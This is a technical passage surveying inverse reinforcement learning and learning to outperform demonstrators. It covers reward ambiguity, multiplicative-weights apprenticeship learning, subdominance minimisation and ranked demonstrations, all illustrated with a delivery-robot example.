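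Any reward function satisfies this equation if p is a planner that ignores its input and always returns π. Amin and Singh showed that watching an optimal expert in several environments can remove much of the ambiguity about the reward. But more environments may not help here, because the planner can change to fit whatever the person does. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result to show how poorly the learner could do. For any policy it chooses, there is a reward function under which its shortfall from the optimum is at least half the largest shortfall possible.

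The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, and show that three absurd explanations are close to the simplest possible:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner returns π whatever the reward.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for doing whatever π prescribes and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
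- The person gets −1 for doing what π prescribes and 0 for anything else, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

A program for any planner and reward that explain the behaviour becomes a program for π if we add a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward. Another short addition turns a program for π into a program for any of the three absurd explanations. So none of these three can be much longer than the shortest explanation.

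Choosing the simplest explanation also fails to distinguish a goal from its opposite. If a planner p and a reward R explain the behaviour, so do the reward −R and a planner that reverses the sign of the reward before applying p. The second description is only slightly longer. An operator who drives the delivery robot fairly well and wants parcels to arrive behaves exactly like one who wants them not to arrive but plans with the sign of the reward reversed. The reversal of w to −w, which prevented a guaranteed improvement over the expert, had the same effect.

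Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the explanation a sensible person would accept is longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify the size of every bias. For example, people will pay different amounts for goods after seeing irrelevant digits from their social security number, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Their separate proofs assume a programming language in which reversing a sign or applying a planner takes little code, and someone could invent a language in which the true explanation was the shortest.

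A poker hand shows how opposite goals can explain the same action. Alice holds a full house and calls a bet from Bob, who has been playing confidently and can beat her only with four tens. She may want to win money and think four tens are unlikely. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has them. Seeing how Alice reached her decision could show which goal she has, but only if we knew what each part of her reasoning referred to. Watching her play other games would also help, but interpreting those games requires assumptions about how people think.

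Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "normative assumptions" for beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. The learner cannot derive these beliefs from observation. People must share some of them, since they often agree about one another's mistakes.

Christiano had described the same difficulty as the "easy" goal inference problem. The learner has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and it must find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He considered this problem wide open except in narrow domains where people act almost rationally and a simple error model is about right. Driving from one place to another might qualify, but designing a city or running a company probably would not. Most of the tasks on which researchers have tested IRL fall under this exception.

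### Learning the biases from data

Shah and colleagues tested which extra assumptions would let a learner infer a person's biases. They first assumed that people plan in the same way in similar environments. This isn't enough, because a person who had the opposite goal and always chose the worst actions for reaching it would behave the same way, and just as consistently. They therefore also assumed either that the learner knows what the person wanted in some tasks or that the person is close to optimal.

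Their planner was a neural network that took a map and a reward and returned a policy. When the rewards for 7,000 tasks were known, they trained the network on those tasks and then, for 1,000 others, adjusted the reward until the network reproduced the demonstrator's behaviour. When no rewards were known, they first trained the network to imitate a simulated optimal agent and then adjusted the network and the rewards together.

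The demonstrators were simulated agents moving around small grids. Half of them had random noise added to their choices. The table shows the percentage of the maximum true reward that a policy earned by optimising the inferred reward.

| Demonstrator | Assumed optimal | Assumed Boltzmann | Biases learned, some rewards known | Biases learned, near-optimality assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3 | 73.9 | 86.9 | 88.5 |
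| Noisy | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 |
| Noisy hyperbolic discounter | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 |
| Noisy and overconfident | 7.0 | 84.1 | 79.2 | 86.3 |
| Average of all 12 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 |

The discounter in the table is "naive", meaning it does not foresee being tempted by nearby rewards. On average, learning the biases worked better than assuming either standard model. When no rewards were known, assuming near-optimality was essential. Without initial training on an optimal agent, the average fell to 2.6%.

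Shah and colleagues nevertheless called their findings mixed, because a neural network only approximates planning. When they replaced it with an exact planner that assumed near-optimal behaviour, the score for the optimal demonstrator rose to 98.1%. The exact planner also scored between 96% and 99% for four of the five noise-free biased demonstrators, even though its model of them was wrong. But it scored only about 9% for two of the noisy demonstrators, and its average over all 12 was 71.9%. These percentages measure how well each method recovered the goal, not whether or by how much the learner beat each demonstrator, and it cannot have beaten the optimal one.

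In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) dropped the planner. They collected behaviour from tasks whose rewards were known and trained a network to predict the reward of any state directly from the behaviour. The method scored close to the maximum on Shah and colleagues' benchmark. In simulated robot-arm tasks, it inferred rewards from arbitrarily poor demonstrations as accurately as those demonstrations allowed. Schwarzer and colleagues proved that, under standard assumptions, as the training data grow, the method's inferences approach the best that any method could make from the same behaviour.

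The known rewards supply the information that Armstrong and Mindermann showed to be missing from behaviour. The guarantee applies only if people behave the same way in the new tasks as in the training tasks. Someone would also have to know the true rewards for many similar tasks, which is difficult when the reason for using IRL is that nobody can write the reward down.

### How wrong the error model can be

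No error model will be exactly right, so it matters how quickly the inferred reward deteriorates as the model gets worse. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give a fairly optimistic answer. Let θ* be the parameters of the true reward and θ̃ those the learner infers. They proved that

E‖θ̃ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) × E[D_KL(actual behaviour ‖ assumed behaviour)]

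D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, averaged here over the states the person visits. Halving the error in the model therefore halves the bound on the squared error in the reward. The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity, which roughly requires that once increasing a reward parameter has made an action less attractive, increasing it further never makes the action more attractive. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates the condition. In their tests on grids and a lunar-landing game, including some with real human demonstrations, small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the reward.

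Hong and colleagues also proved that when actions are continuous, the learner can infer a badly wrong reward even if the person's behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model. The proof alters the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the data, which they consider unlikely in practice.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reject much of this optimism. They object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward, which rarely exists, and that two rewards with similar parameters may rank policies in opposite orders. They instead measure how differently two rewards rank policies. By this measure, almost opposite rewards can produce almost identical behaviour in any model where behaviour varies continuously with the reward, including the Boltzmann model. For example, an expert with very little at stake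 acts nearly at random whether it slightly prefers left or right, so a tiny error in the observed behaviour can reverse the inferred preference.

Even a tiny error in the discount factor can be serious. Suppose the learner assumes γ = 0.99. It can then choose any function Φ of the state and add 0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′ without changing the predicted behaviour. The additions cancel over a run, except for a term that depends only on the starting state. But if the true discount factor is 0.98, 0.01Φ(s′) is left over at every step, and because Φ can be arbitrarily large, this remainder can outweigh the true reward. Skalse and Abate proved a similar result for small errors in the transition probabilities.

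These are worst cases, judged by a stricter test than whether the learner outperforms the expert. An inferred reward can rank many policies wrongly, and the policy that maximizes it can still beat the expert's. Villin and colleagues (2026) analyze a milder case, in which the expert pursues a goal close to the true one. The learned reward is then about as good in new environments as the expert's own idea of the task, and no number of demonstrations removes the remaining error.

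Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the set of possible rewards might avoid some of the worst cases. For instance, a learner whose reward is a weighted sum of a few features cannot represent most choices of Φ. But the restricted set must still contain the true reward, and the learner cannot confirm from the demonstrations that it does.

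## Knowing which features are good and which are bad

The argument against departing from the expert assumed that if the weights w are possible, then −w are possible too. A designer can often rule out −w without knowing w. Someone who can't decide how rough a ride is worth one extra parcel still knows that parcels should arrive and that rough rides are bad. In 2007 Syed and Schapire introduced a method that uses these feature signs, which specify whether more of each feature raises or lowers the true reward. The method keeps the lower limit in Abbeel and Ng's guarantee and removes the upper one.

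### A game against the worst possible weights

Syed and Schapire write every feature so that more of it is better, which means reversing the sign of any feature that is bad. They then assume that the true weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The learner picks a policy ψ, which may be a random mixture of several policies, and an imaginary adversary picks the weights w. The payoff is the learner's gain over the expert under those weights. The learner tries to make it large and the adversary tries to make it small, so the value of the game is

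v* = max over ψ of min over w of w·(µ(ψ) − µ_E)

This is the largest gain over the expert that the learner can guarantee without knowing the true weights.

The adversary does best by putting all the weight on the feature in which the learner has gained least, because a weighted average is never smaller than its smallest term. For the delivery robot, the gains over the expert E are:

| Policy | Gain in parcels | Gain in smoothness | Gain under the worst weights |
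|---|---|---|---|
| E (expert) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | −2 | −2 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 0 |

No mixture of these policies gains more than 1 in smoothness, so v* is 1 and the learner should choose A. Policy C is also a guaranteed improvement, since it never does worse than E and does better whenever parcels count toward the reward. Policy B is not guaranteed to improve on E, because its ride is rough.

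The value v* is never negative. A learner could get a payoff of zero by copying the expert, but the expert may choose some actions at random, and Syed and Schapire allow the learner only deterministic policies and mixtures of them. They therefore use von Neumann's minimax theorem, which implies that the game has the same value if the adversary chooses first. The learner then knows the weights and can pick the best policy for them. Every MDP has a deterministic optimal policy, and the expert cannot beat it, so the payoff is at least zero for any weights.

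Reversing the order also shows that v* is the expert's shortfall from the optimum under the weights that make the expert look best. For E, those weights put everything on smoothness, where E scores 4 and A scores 5. If the expert is optimal under even one permitted set of weights, v* is zero. For example, an operator who drove like B would be the best of the four at delivering parcels, so no policy could be guaranteed to outperform that operator.

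v* is therefore positive exactly when some policy or mixture has more of every feature than the expert. A mixture can achieve this even when no single policy does. Suppose one policy has feature expectations (8, 2) and another has (2, 8). Tossing a coin before each run to choose between them would average (5, 5), which beats E's (4, 4) on both features. Each run would still be worse than the expert's average on one feature, because the guarantee covers only the learner's average.

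The guarantee can also lead the learner to a worse choice. If the true weights were (0.9, 0.1), B would earn 1.5 more than A, but the learner would still choose A to protect against other possible weights.

### The multiplicative-weights algorithm

Solving the game directly is impractical. A task with 100 states and two actions has 2¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, each of which would need its own column in the table of payoffs. Syed and Schapire instead adapted a method that Freund and Schapire had published for playing very large games over many rounds. They called the result Multiplicative Weights for Apprenticeship Learning (MWAL). It works as follows for k features:

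1. Take the environment without its reward, and estimate the expert's feature expectations µ_E by averaging over the demonstrations.
2. Choose a number of rounds T and set β = 1 / (1 + √(2 ln k / T)), which is slightly less than 1.
3. For any policy with feature expectations µ, define the rescaled gain in feature i as G(i, µ) = ((1 − γ)(µ(i) − µ_E(i)) + 2) / 4. If each feature lies between −1 and 1 in every state, this number lies between 0 and 1.
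4. Give every feature a score W(i) of 1.
5. At the start of each round, divide the scores by their total to get weights w that add up to 1.
6. Find an optimal or nearly optimal policy for the reward w·φ(s).
7. Compute or estimate that policy's feature expectations µ.
8. Multiply each score W(i) by β raised to the power G(i, µ), then start the next round at step 5.
9. After T rounds, return the mixture that picks one of the T policies at random, all with equal probability, and follows it for a whole run.

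Because β is less than 1, step 8 reduces the score most for the features on which the learner has gained most. This shifts weight towards the features on which the learner has gained least, as an adversary would, so the next policy has to do better on those.

In the delivery robot example, both weights start at 0.5, and A and C tie for best with 5.5 each. Suppose the learner picks A, γ is 0.9 and there are 2,000 rounds. The rescaled gains are 0.55 for parcels and 0.525 for smoothness, so the weight on parcels drops to 0.4998. A is now the only best policy. Each further round moves more weight to smoothness, which favours A even more, so the mixture consists entirely of A. If the learner had picked C first, only one of the 2,000 policies would have been C.

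Syed and Schapire proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

value of learner ≥ value of expert + v* − ε

provided that the number of rounds T and the number of demonstrations m satisfy

T ≥ 9 ln k / (2(ε′(1 − γ))²)

m ≥ 2 / (ε′(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

Here ε′ is at most a third of what remains of ε after subtracting allowances for several approximations, such as policies that are only nearly optimal and demonstrations that stop after finitely many steps. With 3 features, γ = 0.9, ε′ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05, the formulas give 1,978 rounds and 3,830 demonstrations. The tolerance ε is then at least 1.5, when the largest possible return is 10. A v* of 1, like the delivery robot's, is smaller than that tolerance, so under the theorem the learner could still finish half a point below the expert. Like Abbeel and Ng's formula, this one is for the worst case, and far fewer demonstrations may be enough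 in practice.

Both formulas depend on the number of features only through its logarithm, so using 64 features instead of 3 raises the number of rounds from 1,978 to about 7,500. The bound for Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm grows like k ln k. *Online Apprenticeship Learning* (2021) describes MWAL and the projection algorithm as ways of solving a game between a policy and a set of weights. In the projection algorithm, the weights jump in every round to the best reply to the policies so far, whereas in MWAL they change gradually and the policy is the best reply. According to *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe* (2019), the number of rounds that methods of MWAL's type need cannot grow more slowly than 1/ε², so halving the error takes about four times as many.

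A mixture is also awkward to deploy. As with the projection algorithm, at least one policy in it meets the guarantee on its own, but the learner cannot tell which, because that depends on the true weights. In *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (2008), Syed, Bowling and Schapire rewrote the problem so that standard optimisation software could solve it. Their method returns a single policy that chooses actions based only on the current state, and in their experiments it ran up to a hundred times faster than earlier methods.

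MWAL also requires a model of how the environment responds to actions. When there isn't one, Syed and Schapire suggest estimating the transition probabilities from the expert's own runs and treating any action the expert rarely tried as leading to a "dead state". This requires a number of demonstrations that grows with the cube of the number of states. It also confines the learner to actions the expert took often, which leaves less room to outdo the expert.

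### When a sign is unknown

A designer who does not know whether a feature is good or bad can list it twice, once as it is and once with its sign reversed. Syed and Schapire recommend this, and note that doing it for every feature forces v* to zero. If the learner has more of a feature than the expert, it has less of the reversed feature, and the adversary can put all the weight on the reversed one. This restores the symmetry between w and −w, so the learner can avoid a loss only by matching the expert exactly on every feature.

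One uncertain feature is enough to make v* zero, but it does not rule out every improvement. Suppose the robot's designer knows that parcels are good but is unsure about smoothness. A's worst case is now a loss of 1, because its ride is smoother than the expert's and smoothness might be bad. Policy C matches the expert in smoothness and delivers three more parcels, so it is still a guaranteed improvement. But C's worst-case payoff, when all the weight is on smoothness, is zero, the same as E's. A learner that considers only the value of the game therefore has no reason to prefer C, although C is never worse than E and usually better.

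Some later theory describes MWAL as another matching method. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) presents it as minimising the largest difference between the learner and the expert on any component. That description fits the case where all the signs are unknown, since a difference counts equally whether the learner has more or less than the expert. It leaves out the one-sided version, the only one that guarantees a gain.

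### The driving experiment

Syed and Schapire tested MWAL in a simulator where a car drives through random traffic on a three-lane highway. They defined three features, with higher values being better for each. The collision feature is 0 when the car touches another and 1/2 otherwise, the off-road feature is 0 on the grass and 1/2 otherwise, and the speed feature is 1/2, 3/4 or 1 for the three available speeds. A "fast" expert drove at top speed and did not care about collisions. A "bad" expert drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

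| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Projection algorithm, from the fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| MWAL, from the fast expert | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Projection algorithm, from the bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| MWAL, from the bad expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| MWAL, no expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

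The projection algorithm reproduced both experts, including their collisions. MWAL cut the fast expert's collisions by more than half without slowing down. The theorem guarantees only that MWAL will match this expert, which already drives at top speed. No policy can beat it when the adversary puts all its weight on speed, so v* is zero. MWAL did better than the guarantee because it never reduces a weight to zero, so it trained every policy with some incentive to avoid collisions.

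For the last row of the table, Syed and Schapire set µ_E to zero, so that the learner maximises its own worst-case return instead of its gain over an expert. The resulting policy drove as fast as it could without risking a collision or leaving the road. MWAL produced the same figures from the bad expert's demonstrations, so those demonstrations made no visible difference and the whole improvement came from knowing the signs of the features. The fast expert's demonstrations affected the result, because the learner had to match that expert's speed to be safe against an adversary who valued speed alone.

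Without an expert, the choice of units matters more. Under this rule the delivery robot would choose A, because its lower total, 5, is the highest of the four policies. If the designer counted parcels in dozens, parcels would be the lower total for every policy, and the robot would choose B because it delivers the most. With an expert for comparison, changing the units can change which policy the learner chooses, but it cannot make B a guaranteed improvement.

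This experiment shows that an algorithm can learn to drive better than the expert when it is told correctly which features are good and which are bad. Syed and Schapire could provide that information because they built the simulator and decided what mattered in it. Three features covered everything of interest, and more of each was always better. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about whether people could write a complete and correct list of good and bad features for a real road.

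### Beating every demonstration

Beating an expert's average is a weak aim if the demonstrations vary widely in quality, since the average can be far below the best of them. Ziebart, who had earlier proposed maximum-entropy IRL, turned to this problem with other co-authors. Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization*, aimed to beat every demonstration on every feature. They use cost features, of which less is better, so they too assume that the signs are known. A run that has no more of any cost than a demonstration "Pareto dominates" it, and is at least as good under every set of non-negative weights. This holds even if each demonstrator had different weights in mind, which MWAL does not allow for. The paper calls a policy γ-superhuman if it dominates at least a fraction γ of human demonstrations. (This γ has nothing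 to do with the discount factor.)

It is often impossible to dominate every demonstration. As Ziebart and colleagues illustrate in their slides, the set of policies that beat all the demonstrations shrinks as people add more, and can become empty. One person may have been very fast and another very careful. The researchers therefore minimise the subdominance, which measures how far a run falls short of beating a demonstration on every cost feature by a margin. For feature k, it is

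subdominance_k = max(0, α_k(f_k(learner) − f_k(demonstration)) + 1)

where f_k is the total cost on that feature over the run and α_k is a positive number that sets how sensitive the measure is. The subdominance is zero only if the learner's cost is lower by at least 1/α_k. One version adds up the features and another takes the largest.

Suppose the delivery robot should minimize minutes taken and jolts to the cargo, with α equal to 1 for minutes and 0.5 for jolts. The learner's run takes 8 minutes with 7 jolts, and a good demonstration took 10 minutes with 6 jolts. The subdominance for minutes is zero, because the learner is ahead by more than the required margin of one minute. For jolts it is 0.5 × 1 + 1 = 1.5. A poor demonstration that took 15 minutes with 20 jolts contributes nothing, because the learner beats it on both by more than the required margin. Poor demonstrations therefore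 don't affect training once the learner is well ahead of them, whereas in a method that matches averages they would worsen the learner's performance.

Two of the paper's theorems connect this measure to earlier methods. If we leave out the margin, the summed subdominance is the most by which the learner's run could cost more than the demonstration under any weights between 0 and α. That is the same kind of worst case as in Syed and Schapire's game, except that the adversary can choose new weights for each demonstration. The other theorem splits the weighted distance between a run and a demonstration into two parts:

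distance = (cost of demonstration − cost of learner) + 2 × subdominance without the margin

In the example, the distance from the good demonstration is 2 + 0.5 = 2.5. The demonstration's total cost is 1.5 higher than that of the learner's run, and the subdominance without the margin is 0.5. To minimise the distance, the learner has to give up its two-minute lead as well as its extra jolt, whereas to minimise subdominance it has to correct only the jolt.

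### Training and the generalisation bound

Each training update has four steps:

1. Find the cheapest run for the current cost weights w, using standard planning or reinforcement learning.
2. For each feature, find the demonstrations that this run does not beat by the full margin. Ziebart and colleagues call them support vectors, a term from an older kind of classifier in which only the difficult examples affect the result.
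3. Adjust α_k for each of these demonstrations, upwards if the run has less of cost k than the demonstration did and downwards if it has more.
4. Raise the weight w_k for each feature on which a demonstration is still a support vector, by more when α_k is larger.

In the robot example, the good demonstration is a support vector for jolts only, so the update raises the weight on jolts and the next run is smoother. MWAL also shifts weight to the features on which the learner does badly, but it compares the learner only with the expert's average.

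A learner might dominate the demonstrations it trained on and then fail against new ones. Ziebart and colleagues proved that, averaged over possible training sets of N independent demonstrations,

γ ≥ 1 − (number of support vectors) / N

The proof works by leaving out one demonstration and training again. If that demonstration was not a support vector, the result does not change, and the learner still dominates it. The learner can therefore fail only on support vectors, and at worst it fails on all of them. With 200 demonstrations, of which 30 are support vectors, the learner should on average dominate at least 85% of new demonstrations. If nearly all the demonstrations are support vectors, the guaranteed share is close to zero.

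A further bound uses the mean m and standard deviation s of the subdominance over the training demonstrations. When m is less than 1,

γ ≥ 1 − 1/N − ((N² − 1)/N²) × s²/(1 − m)²

For 200 demonstrations with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.3, this also gives about 85%. The researchers derived both bounds for environments without randomness, and both require the new demonstrations to come from the same population as the old ones. In a random environment, they would need several runs from each demonstrator to estimate the expected costs. They leave the case of a single run to future work.

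### Moving a cursor

Most earlier studies of mixed-quality demonstrations had used computer-generated data. Ziebart and colleagues used recordings of 20 people who each moved a computer cursor to a circle 300 times. They trained on 200 of these tasks and tested on the other 100. The six cost features were the sums of squared position, velocity and acceleration, each measured along the line to the target and at right angles to it.

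The subdominance method dominated 78% of the test demonstrations, while maximum-entropy IRL, followed by full optimisation of the learned cost, dominated 50%. Ziebart and colleagues attribute the difference to outliers, since a few very slow movements have a large effect on a method that is fitted to all the data. When they removed the slowest demonstrations from the training data, maximum-entropy IRL improved to at most 72%. The subdominance method gradually got worse, because some of the removed demonstrations resembled those in the test. It fell behind once 70% of the training data was removed, but kept its lead when the researchers also removed the slowest demonstrations from the test data.

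Beating a person's movement on all six features is a demanding test, and it does not require knowing how people weigh speed against effort. But the features came from the researchers' earlier work on cursor movement. If a person cared about something else, such as keeping the wrist comfortable, they might like a "superhuman" movement less than their own. A computer also has an obvious advantage at this task because it does not have an unsteady hand.

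### Later uses of subdominance

*Superhuman Fairness* (2023) applies the idea to classifiers that make decisions about people. Designers of these classifiers usually have to choose a trade-off between accuracy and fairness in advance. The paper's method instead uses human decisions as demonstrations and trains a classifier to outperform them on several measures of predictive performance and fairness at once. The training covers only the measures that someone has chosen, so a classifier that beats the human decisions on all of them may still be unfair by another standard. Outperforming those decisions may also not be enough if the people who made them were careless or prejudiced.

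*Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to reinforcement learning with neural networks. It starts from the psychologist Herbert Simon's theory that people often settle for an acceptable result without looking for the best one. A policy that dominates a demonstration must be acceptable to the demonstrator, whatever their standard, provided that the standard depends only on the listed costs. The extended method drops the learned cost function and trains the policy to reduce the subdominance itself.

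Shah and colleagues tested it on five simulated control tasks, using 100 demonstrations of each from a deliberately mediocre program. They also tested it on a lunar-landing game played by non-experts. The table gives average true returns. T-REX, from Brown and colleagues' *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations*, learns a reward from ranked demonstrations. Here it used the same cost features.

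| Task | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | GAIL | T-REX | Focused satisficing | Focused satisficing, learned features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 116 | 194 | 200 | 199 | 198 | 200 |
| Lunar lander | 113 | 284 | 256 | 195 | 268 | −269 |
| Hopper | 858 | 3,441 | 601 | 2,657 | 1,470 | 1,373 |
| Half-cheetah | 686 | 1,483 | 1,595 | 1,535 | 1,591 | 1,463 |
| Walker | 891 | 4,293 | 489 | 90 | 1,688 | 2,592 |
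| Lunar lander, human players | 173 | 303 | −254 | −310 | 193 | −487 |

With hand-made features, focused satisficing beat the average demonstration on every task. It beat the best demonstration only on the pole and half-cheetah tasks, where GAIL did too. It scored 20 points more than the human players, whose own returns had a standard deviation of 118. Three other variants of the method, also with hand-made features, scored between −76 and 6 on the human data, so the result depended on details of the training.

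Shah and colleagues also measured how often each policy dominated a demonstration, relative to how often a randomly chosen demonstration did. A score above 1 means the policy is acceptable more often than a typical demonstration. A policy can do well on this score but poorly on true return, or the reverse. On the hopper, GAIL had an acceptability score of 6.40 but a lower true return than the average demonstration. T-REX kept the pole upright almost perfectly but scored close to zero, because it moved the cart about much more than the demonstrator had.

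The worst disagreement occurred on the lunar lander with computer-generated demonstrations. In the last column of the table, a neural network learned three cost features from labels that marked each demonstration as acceptable or not. The resulting policy dominated demonstrations on the hand-made features, and its acceptability score of 2.24 on those features was the highest of any method on this task. But it failed at the task itself, with an average true return of −269, below even the worst demonstration's −196. One possible cause is that the hand-made features add up squared positions, speeds and angles over a run, so a lander that crashes early has less time to build up a high total.

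### Improvement for people who disagree

A policy can also beat the average demonstration by serving only some of the demonstrators. If half of them drive around a muddy field and half drive through it, a single best route may ignore what one half wanted. In *Imitation Beyond Expectation Using Pluralistic Stochastic Dominance*, Farajzadeh, Saeed and colleagues (2025) set the stricter aim of improving on the whole distribution of the demonstrations' rewards, across a range of reward functions. Their method uses optimal transport to pair the learner's runs with demonstrations, so that different kinds of runs can each be compared with the demonstrations they resemble.

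*Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization* (Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues, 2026), a successor to this work, reports figures for a simple case. Its method starts from a cloned policy, and several people rank samples of that policy's behaviour. The new policy must have at least as high an expected reward as the cloned one under every reward function that agrees with at least one person's ranking. The method may therefore move probability from one behaviour to another only if everyone ranks the second at least as high as the first. This is the same standard as a guaranteed improvement, with the cloned policy in place of the expert.

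In the test, a simulated robot crossed a plane for two rankers. Both liked short routes, and one also wanted the robot to avoid certain regions. The new method improved the two rankers' rewards by 0.62 and 0.44 standard deviations. Self-play preference optimisation, which learned directly from pairwise comparisons, improved one ranker's reward by 1.80 and lowered the other's by 0.22. Under an equal mixture of the two rewards, it gained 1.77, compared with 1.09 for the new method. As with the delivery robot's policies A and B, a guarantee for every case meant a smaller average gain.

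### Wrong and missing features

All these guarantees depend on the list of features, which someone has to write. In Syed and Schapire's theorem, the tolerance ε must include 2/(1 − γ) times the largest error, in any state, from using the features to describe the true reward. With γ = 0.9, a largest error of 0.1 adds 2 to the tolerance. In the earlier example with three features, this would raise the tolerance from 1.5 to 3.5, more than a third of the largest possible return.

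A wrong sign does similar damage. If the robot's true weights were (0.2, −0.8), because customers preferred a rougher ride, A would do worse than the expert by 0.4, even though the designer had believed it was certain to do better. For many quantities, neither sign is right. A car can be too slow or too fast, and a room can be too cold or too warm. A designer can replace speed with the distance from the ideal speed, but then has to know what that speed is.

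Missing features are more dangerous for a learner that tries to beat the expert than for one that copies the expert. Suppose the robot's operator always slows down near children, but nobody put children on the feature list. A robot that closely copied the operator would slow down too. A robot that knows only about parcels and smoothness has no reason to, and may drive past at full speed because that delivers more parcels. Milli and colleagues' simulated robot had the same problem when it lacked relevant features.

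Defenders of feature signs can reply that people need to know much less to provide them than to specify a full reward function. People who could not write down a driver's trade-offs would still agree that collisions are bad. A cautious designer can also list many extra features with both signs, which makes the learner match the expert on all of them. The bounds grow only with the logarithm of the number of features. Adding 1,000 such features to the earlier example would raise the requirement from 1,978 rounds to about 13,700, and from 3,830 demonstrations to about 9,000.

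That reply works for features a designer is unsure about, but not for features nobody thought of. Each extra feature with both signs also leaves less room for improvement, and if the list covers everything the expert does, the learner is back to imitation. Ziebart and colleagues assume that someone supplies the cost features, and leave learning them to future work. When Shah and colleagues did learn them, they needed people's judgements of which demonstrations were acceptable, and the lunar lander still crashed in the rankings of true return. Such judgements are still easier to give than a list of features, because a person can see that one run went better than another without saying why. Choosing a feature's sign is also a judgement of this kind, but it only compares runs that differ in that feature alone.

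## What a ranking of demonstrations says about the objective

Suppose that the robot's operator watches two recorded runs and judges that one went better than the other. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the true weights w must satisfy

w·(µ_better − µ_worse) > 0

where each µ is the list of discounted feature totals for one run. The difference in brackets is an observed improvement. The weights that satisfy this inequality all lie on one side of a plane through the origin, so mathematicians call it a half-space constraint. If w lies on one side of the plane, −w lies on the other. A comparison therefore rules out half of the possible weight vectors, and it never leaves both w and −w in play. This breaks the symmetry that made it risky to depart from the expert's behaviour.

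A strict judgement that one run was better than another also rules out the all-zero reward, because under that reward all runs are equally good. Judging only that one run was at least as good as another does not rule it out, and neither does any number of demonstrations alone.

A ranking of 12 demonstrations contains 66 pairs, but the 11 comparisons between neighbours imply the other 55. The improvement from the worst demonstration to the third worst is the sum of two neighbouring improvements, so any weights that rank both neighbouring pairs correctly also rank the worst below the third worst.

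### What an optimal policy leaves open

Rankings can add information even when the expert is optimal. Castro, Li and Zhang (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Ranked Experts*, proved this with a small example, which Brown and colleagues adapted in their paper on automatically ranked demonstrations. An agent can take action a, b or c, each leading to a different state. Action a is best, and b is far worse than c. An optimal expert always takes a, so a learner can explain the demonstrations with a reward of 1 for the state that a leads to and 0 for the other two. This reward gives the right policy, but it treats b and c as equally bad. If the environment changed so that a led to the same state as b, the learner would have no reason to switch to c. If the learner also had a ranked run through each state, with a above c and c above b, it would have to give c's state a higher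 reward than b's.

Brown and colleagues also proved, more generally, that a total ranking of all policies leaves no more ambiguity than knowing an optimal policy does. They measure ambiguity by the volume of the set of weight vectors, of length at most 1, that fit what the learner knows. Knowing that a policy is optimal means knowing that it is at least as good as every other policy. A total ranking includes those comparisons and adds the ones between suboptimal policies, and extra constraints cannot enlarge the set.

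In the delivery robot example, if the true weights are (0.9, 0.1), the order from best to worst is B, C, A, E. Knowing only that B is the best of the four leaves about 40% of all directions for the weights possible, while knowing the full order leaves exactly 25%.

A learner with a mediocre expert has neither of the two kinds of knowledge that this result compares. It has no optimal policy to observe, and its ranking covers only the recorded runs. A single comparison between two poor runs leaves 50% of the directions possible, more than the optimal policy leaves in this example.

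### When a ranking guarantees improvement

A learner can outperform the expert without knowing the weights exactly. It needs a policy that does at least as well as the expert under every set of weights that the comparisons allow. Let d = µ(π) − µ_E be the policy's gain over the expert, as before, and let u₁, …, uₙ be the observed improvements. The policy is a guaranteed improvement exactly when

d = λ₁u₁ + … + λₙuₙ, with no λ below 0

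In other words, its gain over the expert must be a non-negative combination of improvements that someone has already judged to be improvements.

This is sufficient because taking the dot product of both sides with any weights w that fit the ranking gives w·d = λ₁(w·u₁) + … + λₙ(w·uₙ), and no term on the right is negative. If the comparisons are strict and d is not zero, at least one term is positive, so the policy is strictly better than the expert.

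The condition is also necessary, by Farkas' lemma, a standard theorem about linear inequalities. If d is not such a combination, then some w makes every w·uᵢ at least 0 but w·d negative. Those weights fit the comparisons and make the policy worse than the expert. If the comparisons are strict, adding a small enough positive multiple of the true weights to w makes every w·uᵢ positive and keeps w·d negative.

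Knowing the sign of each feature's weight is the special case with one comparison per feature. If two runs differ only in that one delivered an extra parcel, ranking that run higher gives the observed improvement (1, 0). A similar comparison for smoothness gives (0, 1). The non-negative combinations of these two vectors are all the vectors with no negative entry, so the policies guaranteed to improve on the expert are those with at least as much of every feature. MWAL also relies on knowing the signs.

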